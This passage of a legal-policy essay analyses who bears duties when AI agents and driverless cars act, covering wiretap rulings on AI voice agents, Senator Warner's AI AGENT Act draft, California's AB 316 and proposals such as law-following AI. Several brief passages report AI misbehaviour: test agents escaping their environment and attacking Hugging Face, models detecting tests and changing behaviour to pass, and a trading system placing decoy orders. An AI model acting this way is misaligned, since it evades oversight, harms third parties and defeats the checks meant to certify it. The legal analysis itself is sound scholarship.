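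In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin applied the capability test to AI in *Ambriz v. Google* and refused to dismiss the case. Callers to companies such as Verizon had complained that Google's software transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the human staff. Google replied that the software was only a tool and that its terms barred it from training models on the calls without the client's permission. Lin reasoned that Google was capable of using the data because its terms let it do so with permission. Requiring proof of actual use would also have made another clause of section 631 redundant, because that clause already punishes use.

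*Taylor v. ConverseNow* (August 2025) is closer to the carpet cleaner, because the AI itself spoke with the caller. A woman called Domino's to order a pizza, and ConverseNow's voice assistant took her name, address and card details. She alleged that ConverseNow used such calls to improve its own products. Judge Susan Illston allowed her claims to proceed under section 631 and under section 632, which restricts recording confidential conversations.

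The agent speaks for the restaurant, but its maker may be listening for its own purposes, so the software can be used to eavesdrop on a conversation in which it is one of the speakers. A rule attributing the agent's words to the business, like the one in contract law, would settle whose offer the customer accepted, but not who may keep a recording of her voice.

The capability test gives vendors a reason to make reuse technically impossible rather than just promise to avoid it. Its weakness is that almost any company that handles data could use that data somehow, and a small carpet cleaner cannot inspect its vendor's servers. The cleaner could be liable for helping the vendor do something the cleaner knew nothing about, although it might argue that aiding an interception requires knowing about it.

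Both rulings came before the parties had to prove anything, and customers have done worse at later stages. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld judgment for the shoe company Converse in *Gutierrez v. Converse* because the customer had no evidence that the vendor of the company's website chat had read her messages in transit. That October, in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center*, a case about website tracking software, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the defendant, called the California act "a total mess" and urged the legislature to rewrite it. A voice agent may be harder to defend than either product because it has to interpret speech immediately to answer. The vendor could still argue that the words had already arrived when its software read them.

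The carpet cleaner's problem is simpler when the call is on a mobile phone. Section 632.7 forbids recording a mobile call without everyone's consent, and in *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021) the California Supreme Court held that this applies to the parties themselves. The company therefore needs permission to record even if the vendor is only a tool. It can get permission easily by announcing the recording at the start, since a customer who stays on the line will usually have consented. It is much less certain that she has also agreed to let an unnamed vendor use the recording to improve its products. Each violation can cost $5,000, ten times the minimum under the federal telephone act.

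### The duties on one call

The agent could meet several of these duties in its first sentence by naming the carpet cleaner, identifying itself as AI and mentioning both the recording and the vendor. The company must get the consent that the telephone act requires before the agent calls. The company can switch off the recording if the customer objects to it, but the agent can't continue if she objects to the vendor hearing her. A human then has to take over, so the company still needs to employ someone for these calls, which it automated them to avoid.

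| Duty | Who owes it | Overlap, conflict or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain consent to an artificial voice | Whoever makes the call | Gap: the company and the vendor can each say that the other made it |
| Obtain written consent to the sales offer | Whoever makes the call | Conflict: the FCC requires writing, and the Fifth Circuit does not |
| Name the business at the start | Whoever makes the call | Overlap: the same sentence could disclose the AI, but federal law does not require that |
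| Offer a way to stop further calls | Whoever makes the call | Gap: on a mixed call, "stop" may or may not cover appointments |
| Disclose that the caller is AI | The company, in Maine; in Utah, only if asked | Gap: neither Californian bot law covers this call |
| Obtain consent to recording | The company, and the vendor if it also records | Conflict: the company wants a record to prove what the customer agreed to, but needs her agreement to make one |
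| Obtain consent to the vendor's listening | The vendor, and the company if it helps | Overlap: a recording notice may cover this, but perhaps not if it omits the vendor |

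## Proposals for one set of duties for AI agents

The carpet cleaner's call came under telephone, disclosure and wiretap law, and an agent that took a payment would also come under banking law. Some legislators and scholars have proposed rules that would apply to an agent across several of these fields. They disagree about whether the duties should fall on the software, the companies behind it or the person who uses it.

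### The AI AGENT Act

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner's office published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. Of the proposals here, it comes closest to a federal code for consumers' agents. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and it was referred to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The June draft covers a "custodial user agent", which is software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it has more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. A large platform must let its users' agents manage purchases, posts and account settings on the same terms as the users.

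In return, the agent owes its user duties to protect the user's data, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It must also keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. No contract or form of consent can waive these duties.

A provider is any entity that operates or offers such agents. It would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, before its agents use the platforms' interfaces. The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, and it or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or write technical standards for verifying an agent's identity, withdrawing its permission and recording its actions. The FTC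 could remove a provider from the register or fine it, counting each affected user as a separate violation.

The drafters addressed most of these duties to the agent itself, as Utah's legislature did with driving systems. They partly solved the resulting problem by requiring the provider to take "reasonable measures" to keep its agents compliant, and by attributing any "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider. A single bad purchase therefore might not count against the provider. However, another clause lets the FTC deregister a provider whose agent has violated a duty, and that clause does not mention a pattern.

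The rule against self-dealing also refers to the wrong party. It forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent" at the user's expense. When Riedl and Desai's shopping agent chose the more expensive seller, the agent's deployer benefited, so the user would have to rely on the separate rules about foreseeable harm and reasonable expectations.

The definition leaves a larger gap, because an agent with vague, undocumented permissions is not a custodial user agent and so owes none of these duties. Utah made a similar mistake in 2019, when its licensing rule, read literally, applied only to people who already had a licence. The bill's right to use a platform's interface does give providers a reason to document permissions properly. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user.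 Such an agent does not need the interface, so its provider has little reason to register.

The law firm also finds that the bill does not settle when an agent binds its user or who bears the loss from a mistake. It gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The June draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". The draft lists harm to businesses and the government as part of the group's task, but not harm to consumers.

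In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, law professor Goodman (2026) doubts that current technology can meet the bill's demands. An agent can log its actions, but nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why it took them. An agent that misunderstood what a user wanted may therefore be hard to distinguish from one that chose to favour the platform. Goodman also worries about the registration requirement now that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, including the FTC.

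The bill would not cover the carpet cleaner's agent, which acts for a business on the telephone and not for a user on a platform. Nor would it cover the agents in the incident that Warner cited when introducing the bill, because no consumer had authorized them to do anything. OpenAI had reported that day that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Senator Josh Hawley plans a more direct response to such incidents, a bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

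### California removes a defence

California has already enacted a rule that applies across many fields, though it is much narrower in effect. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. The wording covers developers, deployers and users, and its definition of AI is broad enough to include the software in a driverless taxi.

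The section removes a defence but does not create a duty. A person who sues for negligence must still prove every part of the claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, makes this point. Its only example of a defendant trying the defence is Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, which failed.

The rule may matter more in cases about cars, where it makes it harder for a fleet company facing a damages claim in California to argue that the software, not the company, was driving.

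TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), records that amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available. The bill's final text allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other "person or entity".

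A deployer cannot argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and a jury might hear nearly the same evidence for either argument. The difference is clearest when a jury divides the blame, because the jury can assign part of the fault to another company but presumably none to the software.

AB 316 can also work against users. If a customer refuses to pay for an order that her agent got wrong and the shop sues her, she is a defendant who used AI. If the court treated the unpaid bill as harm caused by the agent, she could not argue in her defense that the agent had acted autonomously.

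### Refusing to make software a person

Utah bans recognising AI as a legal person, and Idaho and North Dakota have similar statutes. These laws prevent a company from shifting blame to a machine with its own legal status, but they do not determine which human or company is responsible instead.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also argues that the law can do without personhood, because rules attributing an agent's conduct to somebody can achieve the practical results that supporters of AI personhood want.

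### Should the software or its owner obey the law?

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. They are most concerned about governments using such agents. A human official can refuse an illegal order, but an agent built only to serve its principal might carry it out, and legal immunities often protect both the state and the officials who gave the order. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require that agents in such high-stakes work be designed to refuse illegal actions.

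Earlier versions of this idea required programmers to translate each legal rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that current models can read statutes and reason about them. They also want developers, deployers and users to remain liable, since a design rule is most useful where lawsuits provide little protection.

Imposing a duty on software raises the question of who pays when the software breaks it. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a possible model in Spanish law, which lets investment funds and communities of property owners hold separate assets and be sued or fined without being legal persons. An AI agent could similarly have a reserved sum of money and a developer or administrator to represent it. A company could set aside too little, so the legislature would need to require a minimum, as some states do with insurance for driverless testing.

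Hernandez Delgado is less confident about the technical side. In some experiments, models have detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour to pass. An agent might therefore obey the law during certification and break it afterwards. This weakens the case for relying on tests before deployment, but not the case for making somebody pay when the agent causes harm.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that responsibility should stay with people and companies. AI programs lack human intentions, they argue, so a rule that depends on intent could let those who use the programs escape liability. They propose that courts instead apply objective standards, such as whether the company took reasonable care in designing, training and supervising the system. In their view, nobody should owe a lighter duty of care because they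 replaced a human agent with software.

One reason the law considers intent is to protect human freedom, because people who fear punishment for an innocent mistake may avoid speaking or acting at all. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to current AI programs, which have no such freedom to protect.

This would help with the trading system that learned to place decoy orders, because a regulator would only need to show that its owner had failed to take reasonable precautions. But the owner is still a human or a company, and fear of liability could discourage useful products as well as dangerous ones.

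### Agency law, tort law and rules about conduct

The legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problems that arise when a user delegates decisions to software. An agent of any kind may have information the principal lacks, or serve someone else's interests. According to Goodman, Kolt finds that the duty of loyalty does not transfer easily to AI and would need supporting mechanisms in both the agents' design and the regulations. The threat of a lawsuit can help keep a human agent loyal but has no such effect on software, so a loyalty duty must apply to a company that can change how the software behaves.

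Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven in Belgium thinks tort law, the law of compensation for harm, should be refined in specific places, not overhauled. The Regulatory Review summarises his view that AI raises distinctive liability problems only when systems are complex or benefit third parties. He would treat substandard training data as a manufacturing defect, like a faulty part. He compares the difficulty of proving what caused an AI system's error to medical malpractice cases, where courts already deal with uncertainty about whether the doctor or the illness caused the harm.

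Herbosch's approach uses rules judges already know. Its main weakness for shopping agents is that product liability developed mostly around physical injury and property damage, and a customer who overpays for a hotel room has suffered neither.

In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley question whether lawmakers should define robots and AI at all, because such definitions tend to be too broad or too narrow and soon go out of date. They would regulate behaviour wherever possible. Where the law must distinguish robots from people, they would usually let courts do so case by case. The market access rule for brokers fits this advice.

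The advice is harder to follow when the rule is about who is speaking. A law that requires a caller to disclose that it is a machine has to distinguish machines from people. A conduct rule also has to name someone to carry it out, as the market access rule names the broker.

### Levels of autonomy borrowed from cars

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, uses British law on automated vehicles as a model for AI agents. It proposes five levels of autonomy, based on how many kinds of task an agent performs, who decides when and how it acts, and what outside tools it can reach. As the user's control declined, responsibility would move from the user towards the developers, including the companies that build the model, connect it to tools or otherwise shape what the agent can do.

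This would give companies a reason to build in controls. If a fully autonomous shopping agent exposed its developers to more liability than one that asked before paying, some developers would make their agents ask. Interface also suggests insurance that pays the injured person quickly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, as happens under British law for automated vehicles.

Interface's brief is unclear about the most important boundary, the level at which liability starts to shift from users to developers. Its summary begins the shift at Level 3, while the main text still treats users as being in charge at that level. The British Act is also a weaker precedent for shifting liability than Interface suggests. Interface describes the manufacturer as directly liable for driving offences under the Act, but the Act mainly gives the user immunity and exposes the company to regulatory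 penalties.

A car's maker designs it for a particular level, but a user can change an agent's level with a setting. If she turns off purchase approvals, she has less control over each purchase and so, on a simple reading of the scheme, less liability. Interface notes this danger and argues that users should remain responsible for choosing and deploying an agent carefully. That is sensible, but it means a court cannot decide a case from the level alone.

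Interface also concedes that driving is a more limited task than a general-purpose agent's work, and that agents have no authorisation regime like the British one. It could offer little evidence that the British liability rules work, because automated vehicles were not yet in use on British roads at the time.

### Who would be the provider?

The Uniform Act works because one company can declare itself the driver and the state can refuse to register a car without such a company. Any of the three parties behind an AI agent could be the counterpart to that company.

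The developer knows most about the model and often has the most money. But it may not know what a particular agent is doing, especially if anyone can download the model. The user knows the purpose of the task and chooses the permissions, but usually cannot inspect the software. The deployer is in the best position for most consumer purchases, because it can set spending limits, keep records and add a confirmation step.

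Warner's draft broadly makes the same choice by regulating whoever "operates or offers" the agent. It also counts a user who runs an agent only for herself as a provider. Someone running a downloaded model on a home computer would have to register with the FTC before using the interfaces, and would owe a provider's duties mainly to herself. Counting her as a provider leaves no gap in the definition but does little to protect her.

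Making the deployer responsible for everything its agents do would cause problems in contract law. Read literally, the rule would make the deployer the buyer of every printer cartridge that customers ordered through its agents. Making the user responsible instead would keep her as the buyer but leave her with the cost of the software's errors. Even if the deployer were treated as the party that started a payment, the user might not get a refund under Regulation E. In the carpet cleaner's case, it is unclear whether the deployer is the vendor, which offers the agent, or the cleaning company, which uses it.

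The statutes on contracts, payments and telephone calls also have no common term like "driver" in a vehicle code. They refer to the person bound by a contract, whoever initiates a transfer and whoever makes a call, and the right way to adapt each term to AI agents may differ.

A better general rule for purchases would keep the user as the buyer, so the shop could rely on the sale, and require the deployer to reimburse her for any loss caused by the agent departing from her instructions. The draft's duty to keep records would help show what those instructions were, but it would not settle disputes over vague requests, such as the one for a good hotel.

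The divided rule would still need something like vehicle registration to make deployers accept it. Warner's bill uses access to large platforms for this purpose, but that gives no protection on smaller sites or against an agent that imitates a human user. Banks could also refuse payments from unregistered agents, but they would first have to recognise those agents.

The FTC could also set terms for agents in particular commercial settings, including what a user may delegate. That would divide an open-ended activity into bounded ones, such as booking travel or managing investments. It would also bring back much of the field-by-field work that a general code was meant to avoid.

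### One hundred cartridges under each proposal

Suppose the woman who wanted ten cartridges lives in California and uses a deployer's shopping agent built on another company's model. Without asking her to approve the purchase, the agent orders 100 from a marketplace large enough for Warner's draft to cover. The marketplace's software accepts the order, and the marketplace refuses a return. She has spent $1,800 more than she intended.

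| Proposal | Who might answer for the mistake | What stands in her way |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | The provider, to the FTC | She can complain and demand the agent's records, but the draft gives her no right to sue |
| AB 316 | The deployer or developer, if she proves a claim | Courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss |
| Ban on AI personhood | Nobody in particular | The ban rules out the software but names no one else |
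| O'Keefe and colleagues | The agent, if it broke a law | Ordering too many cartridges is probably lawful |
| Ayres and Balkin | The companies, if they failed to take reasonable care | She remains bound to the marketplace and must show what a careful company would have done |
| Agency law, Kolt's lens | The agent, for exceeding its authority | The agent has no money, and the marketplace may say it appeared to have authority |
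| Herbosch | The maker of a defective product | Product liability may not cover a bad purchase |
| Casey and Lemley | Whoever a conduct rule names, such as a seller required to query unusual orders | A legislature or agency must first write the rule |
| Interface | Mainly the developers, because the agent controlled the purchase | The levels would guide a court but do not themselves create a claim |

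The agent's records may be the most useful thing any of these proposals would give her, because they could show that she asked for ten and help her prove a claim against the deployer under ordinary contract law. Warner's draft also prevents the deployer from using its terms of service to waive the agent's duty to follow her directions, but a court would have to decide whether that helps her in a private lawsuit.

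If the agent had shown her an order for 100 and she had approved it without reading the number, her position would be worse under several of the proposals. Interface's scheme would assign her more of the responsibility, and under agency law she would probably have authorized the purchase herself. She could still have a claim under Ayres and Balkin's test if the deployer had designed a confirmation screen that made the quantity easy to miss.

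## How errors arise, spread and get repaired under each approach

Many mistakes in the vehicle codes reappear in the proposals for AI agents, such as duties on software that cannot pay and definitions that miss the case the drafters meant to cover. Some mistakes will get through whichever method a legislature uses, so it matters how much harm each does before somebody corrects it. To judge how safe an error is, it helps to ask whether someone is answerable while the error stands, whether anybody is likely to notice it before it causes harm, how many duties fail together, and how fast somebody can repair it.

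The federal brake-pedal rule does well on all of these except speed. Manufacturers stayed answerable for certifying their cars, Google noticed the problem before such cars carried paying passengers, and the obstacle was a single rule. But after more than ten years, NHTSA had still only proposed a change. Florida's crash-aid exemption is a more dangerous error because one badly chosen condition disables three duties. It can leave nobody answerable under that section, and the first sign of the problem may be an injured cyclist.

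### An invented example with 200 duties

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle code contains 200 duties that assume a human driver. Under clause-by-clause amendment, each duty has an independent 5 per cent chance of binding nobody. Under a single definition, there is a 5 per cent chance that the definition names nobody who can owe a duty, in which case all 200 duties bind nobody. Both methods leave an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 duties that bind nobody.

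The number of gaps varies much more with one definition than with separate amendments, even though the averages are equal. With separate amendments, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3, so the legislature will usually end up with between four and sixteen gaps. With one definition, it is 200 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 44, because there are always either zero or 200 gaps. The definition has a 95 per cent chance of leaving no gaps, compared with 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, for separate amendments. A legislature that can tolerate a few gaps but not 200 should therefore prefer separate amendments.

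The example gives equal weight to a duty to help an injured person and a duty to carry a mirror. Drafters who work clause by clause can give more attention to the duty to help and reduce its chance of failure, whereas one definition exposes both duties to the same risk. But drafters with only one sentence to write can spend all their time on it. If that reduced the chance of error from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the average number of unbound duties would fall from ten to two.

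It also leaves out how soon people discover errors. Suppose each duty comes up twice a year, at random times. If the definition has failed, the first case arises within about a day, and any lawyer who reads it will see that the other 199 duties have the same defect. With ten separate gaps, the first case takes about 18 days to arise and reveals only one of them. The last of the ten comes up after about a year and a half, on average. But large failures can also stay hidden. An injured person in Texas might discover the effect of the change from "solely" to "including" only in the middle of a lawsuit.

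### Mistakes with a shared cause

The assumption that gaps are independent is the weakest part of the example. Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions, running them all and accepting the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 programs written to one specification failed independently. According to teaching notes from the University of Washington, similar errors often arose in different versions, so extra versions may add some reliability, but less than they would if failures were independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems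 require.

Lawyers who amend 200 sections resemble those programmers because they work from the same list of trigger questions, have the same understanding of how the machine behaves, and reuse phrases, as Florida's did in its crash sections. States also copy one another, which is presumably why Texas, Arizona and South Dakota have nearly the same catch-all clause for trucks. If the failures of any two duties in the example had a correlation of 0.1, the variance in the number of gaps would be 1 + (199 × 0.1), or 20.9, times as large. The average would still be ten gaps, but the standard deviation would rise from about 3 to about 14. Clause-by-clause amendment therefore protects a code against one large failure less well than the simple calculation suggests.

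Engineers call this a common-cause failure, but the term fits repeated drafting errors better than it fits a single definition. It usually describes redundant parts, such as two pumps that can each do the same job, failing together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on nuclear plants, distinguishes this from a digital control system whose failure disables several different functions. It recommends mapping that second kind of dependency explicitly instead of estimating it from past joint failures. A definition of "driver" belongs to the second kind, because the duties that rely on it, such as signalling a turn and calling an ambulance, cannot substitute for each other. A drafter can map these duties fairly easily by searching the statutory code for the word "driver".

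The chance of joint failure also depends on the cause. For one type of pump failure, Ma and colleagues estimate the chance that exactly two pumps fail at 1.07 per cent overall, 1.94 per cent when the cause is human error and 3.47 per cent when it is the environment. Their estimates come from a database in which common-cause events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. The 5 per cent in the vehicle-code example is not based on such data. A misread section and a mistaken belief about how driverless cars work could have quite different chances of spreading.

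### No responsible party, no permission to operate

Nuclear regulators require redundant and diverse systems so that one digital failure does not disable everything. A vehicle code can also have a backup rule that bars a machine from operating unless somebody has accepted responsibility for it, as the Uniform Act's registration requirement does. The rule can require a named party for every duty or, less strictly, one company that accepts whatever duties the rest of the code leaves unassigned.

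| Method | No fallback | A named party for every duty | One company for all unassigned duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause-by-clause amendment | About 10 duties bind nobody | Operation almost certainly blocked, since the chance of no gaps is 1 in 28,500 | Cars run, and the company owes about 10 leftover duties |
| Single definition | A 5 per cent chance that all 200 duties bind nobody | A 5 per cent chance that operation is blocked | Cars run if a company accepts all 200 duties; otherwise blocked |

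Under the strict version, clause-by-clause amendment comes close to a ban if officials check every duty. The looser version works with either method, but it adds a second definition, which must not share the weakness of the original. If a code names software as the operator and the fallback rule requires only that the car have an operator, every car passes. The rule must require a person or company that has money and that a court can find.

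The fallback rule also fails to detect a duty assigned to the wrong party. Suppose half of the faulty definitions name nobody and the other half name the wrong party, such as the employee who switched on forty taxis. The rule stops only the cars with no named party, so the taxis run with the wrong person answerable for them.

The fallback rule can also lead to more deaths or injuries if the blocked machine is safer than what people use instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a driverless fleet would injure 10 people a year doing work in which human drivers injure 50. If the definition fails and repair takes seven years, letting the fleet run would mean 70 injuries to people whom nobody owed a driver's duties. Keeping it off the road under the fallback rule would mean 350 injuries, 280 more, though each victim would have a driver to hold responsible.

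In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) make the same objection to what they call the precautionary approach, which restricts a technology until its supporters justify it. Further tests of a cancer treatment may reveal a lethal side effect, but patients who need it may die in the meantime. *Structuring Techlaw* contrasts the precautionary approach with the permissive approach, which allows a technology until specific harms become apparent.

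The number of extra injuries caused by the block depends mostly on who can lift it. If a company can do so within a month by signing a declaration, the delay in the example leads to about three extra injuries. If only the legislature can lift it, the number may approach 280. If the fleet turns out to be no safer than human drivers, the block causes no extra injuries, though nobody can be sure of that until the cars have driven many miles.

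### How long repairs have taken

The dates of amendments give some idea of how long a legislature or agency takes to amend a law or rule. The times below run from the original law or rule, except in two cases where the date of the complaint or incident is known and they run from that date instead.

| Problem | Starting point | Change | Time | Who made it, and when they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
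| Florida: whoever starts the car is its operator | 2012 | 2019 | 7 years | Legislature; 60-day regular session every year |
| Texas: the system's owner is the operator | 2017 | 2025 | 8 years | Legislature; 140-day regular session in odd-numbered years |
| Utah: a rule on the system's responsibility omits some equipped cars | 2019 | 2026 | 7 years | Legislature; 45-day session every year |
| New York: one hand on the wheel | Smith's complaint, 2012 | 2017, for tests only | 5 years | Legislature; usually January to June every year |
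| California: no traffic notice for an empty car | 2012 | July 2026, under AB 1777 | 14 years | Legislature; meets for much of every year |
| California: regulator can only suspend or revoke a permit | 2018 | April 2026 | 8 years | Motor vehicle department; no session to wait for |
| California: stalled cars obstruct emergency crews | Blackout, December 2025 | Signed September 2026, effective July 2028 | 9 months to enact, about 2½ years to take effect | Legislature |

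Legislative calendars explain only a small part of these delays. An error found in Texas just after the regular session ended in June 2025 would have had to wait about nineteen months for the next one, unless the governor called a special session. Florida's longest wait is less than a year. Yet Florida went through six annual sessions before it changed its definition, and Texas went through three regular ones. Each state needed only a few sentences to correct its definition, so a single definition was easy to repair, although years passed before either state did so.

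The table probably makes repair look faster than it is, because it includes only problems that somebody addressed. It omits, for example, Georgia's incomplete definition of a driver, which was still in the code three years later. Some repairs, including those in Florida and Texas, created new gaps.

Crootof and Ard attribute slow repair largely to who has reason to organise, rather than to drafting. Companies have a strong reason to organise against a rule that wrongly blocks their product, but people injured by a product the law wrongly treats as safe are usually scattered, and each has too little at stake to organise. Industry lobbyists held off rules on lead in petrol for more than fifty years after the health risks became known. Congress, by contrast, passed a law on deepfakes about a year after they came to public attention, when politicians themselves were likely targets.

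The vehicle record only partly supports this. Companies wanted the brake-pedal rule changed and still waited more than a decade, so organised pressure does not guarantee a quick repair. But the fastest act in the table followed a failure that affected cities and fire departments, which can lobby much more effectively than a single injured cyclist. A gap that harms a few unconnected people may last longest, even if one sentence would fix it.

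Broad rules can also be politically harder to reopen. Crootof and Ard observe that lawmakers may see less need to act when some law already covers a subject, and may not want to revisit the compromises behind it. A legislature that has passed one definition of the driver could easily consider the subject closed. Crootof and Ard cite the law professor Paul Ohm, who sees an advantage in narrow rules because they stop mattering when people change technologies, as a law about telephones does when people move to the internet. But some narrow rules keep applying after the technology changes. Crootof and Ard found that New York still required a seat for the operator in passenger elevators open to the public.

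### Agency powers

An agency can correct an error without waiting for a legislative session, as California's motor vehicle department did with the deadline for passing on notices under AB 1777. But an agency may be slow to use its power. The same department took eight years to give itself any sanction milder than suspending a permit.

The scope of an agency's power determines which errors it can correct. The Texas Public Safety Commission can exempt automated vehicles from a traffic law, which helps when a law written for human drivers blocks them. It cannot use that power to assign a duty that the law leaves with nobody. Britain's power to adapt old traffic laws can add duties as well as remove them, but not for an empty car.

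Legislators can also require an agency to look for problems. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, officials consider requests for exemptions every three years. Crootof and Ard report that this process had produced exemptions for fourteen classes of works by 2021, but that many scholars consider it badly flawed. A similar hearing on vehicle law would give somebody like the cyclist a scheduled chance to complain, but people in a scattered group might still not show up.

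### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen writes in *Temporary Legislation* that an overwhelming portion of what Congress enacts is temporary in this sense. The clause makes legislators return to a law even if nobody has complained, but if they miss the date, the effect depends on what expires.

New York gave its exemption for autonomous vehicle tests an expiry date. FleetOwner's *New York approves one-year autonomous vehicle pilot program* explains that the 2017 law relaxed the rule requiring drivers to keep one hand on the wheel for one year. The Alternative Fuels Data Center, a federal information service, records that the 2018 version required officials to report on every authorised test by June 2019. The authority to test was later due to end in April 2024, and the governor proposed extending it to April 2026 (Bloomberg Law's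 *NY Governor Proposes Extension of State Autonomous Vehicle Pilot* (2024)). A New York State Assembly summary of the 2026 budget bill lists another change to the law's duration. The deadlines led legislators to revisit the exemption, but the one-hand rule was still in place after nine years.

If New York had let the exemption lapse, the old duty would have returned and the tests would have had to stop. By contrast, when a rule that imposes duties expires, the activity can remain lawful with nobody bound by those duties. According to a study in the files of the Alaska Legislature, Florida's statute on motor carriers expired on 1 July 1980, and legislators dealt with safety regulation only later, in two separate bills. A sunset clause on a single definition would be riskier still, because the old meaning of "driver" would apply again to all 200 duties on the same day. The clause would need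 a fallback rule to keep the cars off the road until somebody had accepted those duties.

Most research on sunset clauses concerns whole agencies. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 42 agencies and programs abolished since 1977 and another 54 transferred or consolidated. The threat of expiry can therefore be real, but closing an agency is very different from finding a wrong word in a traffic code. The Center for Effective Government describes a survey in which 32 of 45 states had tried a sunset process and half of those had dropped it. South Carolina ended its own in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they brought in.

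*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared the fifty states and found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. Such a reduction is a poor measure of repair, since it can come from losing duties that people needed. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work* reports research by one of its own staff that links agency sunsets to a rise of 27 to 60 per cent in economic output per person. An effect that large is hard to believe, and even if real it would be weak evidence that legislators had corrected their errors. The finding on Tennessee is more useful. Administrative rules there expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, and the institute attributes the results to agencies taking the threat of expiry seriously.

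### Scheduled reviews and catch-all clauses

A law subject to a scheduled review cannot expire by accident, because it stays in force even if the review never happens. But officials can ignore the review. British ministers must generally review regulations with significant effects within five years. The Regulatory Policy Committee scrutinises the evidence for British regulations. Its *Is regulation working as intended* (2021) found that departments completed 72 per cent of required reviews on time between 2016 and 2018, but fewer than 40 per cent in the following two years, partly because of the pandemic. The committee still described a huge backlog in *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026).

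The Social Market Foundation's *Are regulations achieving their objectives* (2023) attributes the missed reviews to limited political benefit, low priority and fear of exposing earlier failures. In *From review to reform* (2026), the committee complains that, too often, reviewers complete a review and find a regulation working less well than it should, but nothing changes. A review clause would be stronger if it required a named official to propose a correction or publish reasons for leaving the text unchanged.

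A catch-all clause needs no review date, and from the first day it covers any duty the drafters forgot. But a court usually decides what the clause means only after somebody has been harmed, and one bad phrase, such as Michigan's on physical acts, can affect as many duties as a bad definition. If the clause instead required the responsible company to have a person do whatever the machine could not, an overlooked duty would still bind somebody until the legislature amended the statute.
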